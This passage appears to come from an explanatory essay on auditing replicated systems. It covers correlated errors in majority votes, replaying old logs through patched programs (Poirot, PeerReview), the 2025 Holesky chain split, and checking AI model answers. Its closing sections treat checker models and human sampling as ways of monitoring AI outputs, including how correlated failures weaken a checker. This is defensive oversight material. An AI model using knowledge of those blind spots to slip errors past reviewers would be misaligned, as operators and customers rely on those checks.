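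Their worked example uses a slightly different pattern of errors. With probability ρ, all copies get the same result from a single draw, which is wrong with probability ε. Otherwise each copy errs independently with probability ε. If B is the chance that a majority of N independent copies err, the vote's error rate is:

E = ρε + (1 − ρ)B

With ρ = 0.4, ε = 5% and five copies, this gives 2% + 0.6 × 0.12%, or about 2.07%. This is higher than 2.03% because the copies now err independently on 60% of inputs at a rate of 5%, instead of on 98% of inputs at 3.06%. Both figures approach 2% as the number of copies grows.

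In this example, ρ is also the correlation between the errors of any two copies, so an operator might hope to measure the correlation and calculate the limit. But Anchan and Sen show that the same accuracy and correlation can produce very different limits. The highest possible one is:

ρε(1 − ε) / (ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²)

For ε = 5% and ρ = 0.4, the limit can be anything from 0 to about 8.6%. At the upper end, each copy fails slightly more than half the time on 8.6% of inputs and hardly ever on the rest. A majority vote among many copies would then be wrong more often than a single copy.

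The theorem counts answers only as right or wrong. If copies that fail together give different wrong answers, a cross-check would detect the disagreement, and the correct answer might still get the most votes. The proof can't show whether real models fail in the pattern it assumes.

### Running old logs through a corrected program

A replay can't detect a bug that every copy shares until someone discovers the bug and corrects the program. The auditor can then run the old inputs, which are still in the logs, through the corrected version.

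Web security researchers have built tools that work this way. The slides for Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich's *Efficient Patch-based Auditing for Web Application Vulnerabilities* give the example of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A flaw that became public in March 2012 let an attacker replace any user's public key, which GitHub used to check who could change a project. Someone had used it to alter Ruby on Rails, a widely used project. Others might have known about the flaw for months or years, and fixing it didn't reveal who had used it or what they had changed.

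*Retroactive auditing*, by Wang, Zeldovich and Kaashoek, proposes running two copies of the code, one with the security patch and one without, on the same recorded inputs. Poirot, a system Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich presented in 2012, does this for web applications. It records every request to the server during normal operation. Once there is a patch, it reruns the requests with both versions of the software and reports any that execute differently, because these may have exploited the flaw.

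The main difficulty is the amount of computation needed to rerun everything. Poirot reduces this partly by filtering requests by their control flow, the path each one took through the program. A request that never reached the patched code can't run differently, so Poirot doesn't need to rerun it.

PeerReview's logs suit this method because they already contain the inputs and are hard to falsify. If a node has passed its audits, its recorded outputs match what the old program would produce, so the auditor only has to run the corrected program. In the toy example, the corrected server puts C's request on hold, and the mismatch with the log reveals the wrong grant.

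Errors after the first one are harder to find. The log may later show C releasing 8 units that it never received in the corrected run, and from then on the recorded inputs no longer match that run. Restarting the corrected program from the old program's state doesn't solve this, because that state is also wrong, recording ten units as left while A holds five. The auditor can still check the rest of the log against the rule that no more than ten units may be held at once.

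The logs must also contain everything the corrected program reads. To save bandwidth, Haeberlen and colleagues let a node replace any part of a message that its program never examines with a hash when it sends its log to a witness. For example, a witness of a routing program may get only the header of each message. If the corrected program also reads the rest of the message, the witness can't run it on the log until the node supplies the original, which the node may have deleted by then. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months, which would not be long enough if attackers had known about the flaw for years.

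### Programs that audit each other

The auditor doesn't have to wait for a correction if another implementation of the protocol already exists. Haeberlen and colleagues noticed this unexpected benefit of PeerReview. When nodes run different implementations and each uses its own as the reference, an audit reveals any case the implementations handle differently, and the evidence lets developers reproduce the difference.

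An audit that uses diverse programs is less demanding than N-version programming, where the majority of the programs have to be right. In an audit, one program that disagrees is enough to signal a fault, even if four others share a bug.

But a failed replay doesn't show which program is wrong. A witness running a faulty implementation would find that a correct node's log fails the replay and, under PeerReview's usual rules, would declare that node exposed. The guarantee that no correct node is ever exposed therefore doesn't hold between different implementations, unless the nodes treat a mismatch as something for developers to investigate rather than as proof of a fault. The developers then have to compare both programs with the specification, which may itself be incomplete.

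### The Holesky incident

In February 2025, the same mistake in several separately written programs disrupted Holesky, a public network for testing changes to Ethereum. An Ethereum node runs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which follows the chain and votes on it. Five teams had written execution clients for Holesky.

On 24 February, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra. According to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*, three of the five teams had not set the correct address for validator deposits, which differs between Ethereum's main network and each test network. When someone made a deposit, the chain split because Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted an invalid block that Erigon and Reth rejected.

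Different teams wrote the three faulty clients, but their mistake had a common source. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* reports that the specification for the change gave only the main network's address.

Seri-Levi says in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that developers found the cause within an hour, and the teams quickly released corrected clients. But most validators ran one of the three faulty clients and had already voted for the invalid chain. According to ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective*, a checkpoint on that chain became justified with votes from 71% of the stake, more than the required two-thirds.

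The invalid chain could also have become final. ChainSafe, which develops the consensus client Lodestar, ran all its Holesky validators with Geth. It shut them down about an hour and a half after the upgrade to prevent this. The team behind Lighthouse, another consensus client, had already done the same. ChainSafe thinks an unrelated bug may also have helped by keeping validators with 5–6% of the stake offline.

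#### Why honest validators could not simply switch

Ethereum's voting rules made it hard for honest validators to correct their mistake. As in Casper FFG, a validator may not vote for two different targets at the same height or cast a vote that spans another of its own. Suppose that the last checkpoint common to both chains is at height 10:

1. A validator votes from 10 to 11 on the invalid chain. Two-thirds of validators do the same, so checkpoint 11 becomes justified.
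2. The validator votes from 11 to 12, still on the invalid chain.
3. Its operator installs the corrected client. The valid chain has no justified checkpoint after 10, so the validator's next vote has to start there.

The validator would be slashed for voting from 10 to 12, which has the same target height as its vote from 11 to 12, or from 10 to 13, which surrounds that vote. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* describes such a validator as trapped. It can't help the valid chain until that chain has justified a later checkpoint without it, but justification requires two-thirds of the stake, and most of the stake was in the same position.

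The rules can't make an exception for honest corrections, because they apply to votes regardless of the reasons for them. An attacker who wanted to finalise two chains could also claim to be correcting a mistake.

Validator software normally has slashing protection, which refuses to sign a vote that conflicts with an earlier one. Operators could also use it to quickly check their own past votes. The developers' *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes* say that if a validator could vote on the valid chain with the protection on, it had probably not voted for the invalid one.

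Nodes had trouble even finding the valid chain. Consensus clients catch up by following the chain with the most votes without verifying its transactions, and they ignore any branch that doesn't include the latest justified checkpoint. Most votes were for the invalid chain, and Seri-Levi reports that Lighthouse nodes got stuck on it. The developers of Lighthouse and Lodestar both added an option that lets operators override the majority by specifying a block to reject.

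#### How the network recovered

At one point, the valid chain was producing only 12–25% of the expected blocks. The *Debrief Notes* give a goal of 75% before any mass slashing, and a plan to slash validators in batches to avoid overwhelming the network. EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025) told operators on 27 February not to remove their slashing protection, then told them the next day to remove it and come back online.

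The valid chain became final on 10 March, nearly two weeks after the upgrade, according to Cryptonewz. *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* (Beiko, 2025) reports that inactivity leaks had been extensive by then. *Holesky path forward* estimates that about a million validators had been slashed or had left. Because the network removes validators slowly, the exit queue was expected to last until June 2026. Developers could not use Holesky to test Pectra's feature for merging validators until the queue cleared.

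The deposits were worthless because Holesky is a test network. On the main network, slashing that many validators at once would cost each of them its whole deposit.

The incident supports using different implementations to audit each other. A node running Geth would have passed a replay against Geth, but Erigon and Reth rejected the block immediately. If all five clients had used the wrong address, the chain would not have split, and the first sign of trouble would probably have been a deposit that never took effect.

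It also shows that the share of validators using each implementation matters. ChainSafe later planned to divide its validators equally among the five execution clients. If the whole network had done this, the three faulty clients would have had 60% of the stake, less than the two-thirds needed to justify the invalid checkpoint. Both chains would have stalled, but honest validators could have switched chains without breaking the rules once they had the corrected clients.

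### What takes the place of a patch for an AI model?

In the pharmacy example, the model tells customers that eight tablets a day are safe when the limit is four. Someone with other information has to notice the mistake before anyone can search the records for similar ones.

The pharmacy could put its old questions to a later model and look for different answers, but these would be harder to interpret than differences caused by a patch. A patch changes a few lines of a program, so it is usually clear why the output changed. A new model has different weights throughout and will phrase almost every answer differently, so the pharmacy would have to compare something narrower, such as the number of tablets. Even then, a difference doesn't show which model is right, and the new one may repeat the old mistake.

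The pharmacy could imitate a patch more closely by keeping the same model and adding the drug's official leaflet to the model's instructions. It could then run each old question with and without the leaflet, as Poirot runs a request with and without a patch. If the model is deterministic, any difference between the two answers comes from the leaflet.

A test of outcomes works more like a specification. A script could extract the dose from each recorded answer and compare it with the official limit. Other tests could check whether a piece of code runs or whether a borrower repaid a loan. Such tests cover only part of what a model does, and some results arrive long after the decision.

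The test also has to measure the right thing. Anchan and Sen gave a small open model 100 arithmetic problems, twice each, after about 63,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for the answer on a separate final line. The model got the number wrong in 12 of the 200 attempts. It left out the final line in 51, but 47 of those still had the right number. Its failure rate was therefore 6% if the test checked only the number, and 29.5% if it also required the final line.

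Another model can check the answers, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Anchan and Sen express this as:

effective recall = q(1 − r)

Here q is the share of errors the checker would catch if its own failures were unrelated to the generator's, and r is the probability that the two share the cause of a failure. If q is 90% and r is 40%, the checker catches 54% of errors. They suggest that a checker that starts without the generator's conversation may share fewer of its failures, but have not tested this.

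Human reviewers can use information that no copy of the model has, but they are too slow to check everything, so checking a random sample of unanimous answers is a good use of their time. In the earlier example, five copies agree on about 86% of inputs and are all wrong on 2%, so about 2.3% of their unanimous answers are wrong. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen unanimous answers has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, and may recognise the mistake. The pharmacist could then search the records for every other answer about the same drug.

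### Who is responsible for a shared defect?

When all copies run a faulty program, their operators can use the records to clear themselves of blame. An operator whose log passes a replay can show that it ran the software it was given, without changes. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a similar benefit for internet providers, which could use such evidence to prove to customers that they did not cause a routing failure.

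Responsibility may then fall on whoever supplied the shared part. If the supplier signed the program or the model's weights, the signature proves where the defect came from. In IA-CCF, members of the consortium change the service's code through transactions in the ledger, so the ledger shows which version was in force when an error occurred and how members adopted it. But proving that the supplier broke a promise also requires a specification or contract that the program violates, and suppliers of AI models may promise little about the accuracy of individual answers.

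The supplier may also have had a good reason for the mistake. The three Ethereum teams, for example, left out an address that their specification didn't give. Besu's developers recommended that all clients standardise their configurations, avoid relying on default values, and stop with an error if a value is missing. These changes address the common cause, which slashing individual validators could not have done.

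Records also help limit the damage. If each log entry includes the version of the model that produced the answer, the supplier can find every operator that used the faulty version. The operators can then find the affected answers and warn the people who received them. Without records, the pharmacy would have to warn every customer or none.

But a warning comes too late for a customer who has already taken eight tablets. And no one will search the records until someone outside the group of copies notices a problem. On Holesky, two clients disagreed with the other three as soon as the faulty block appeared, and developers found the cause within an hour. At GitHub, no part of the system produced a result that conflicted with the flawed program's, so the flaw could have gone unreported for years.
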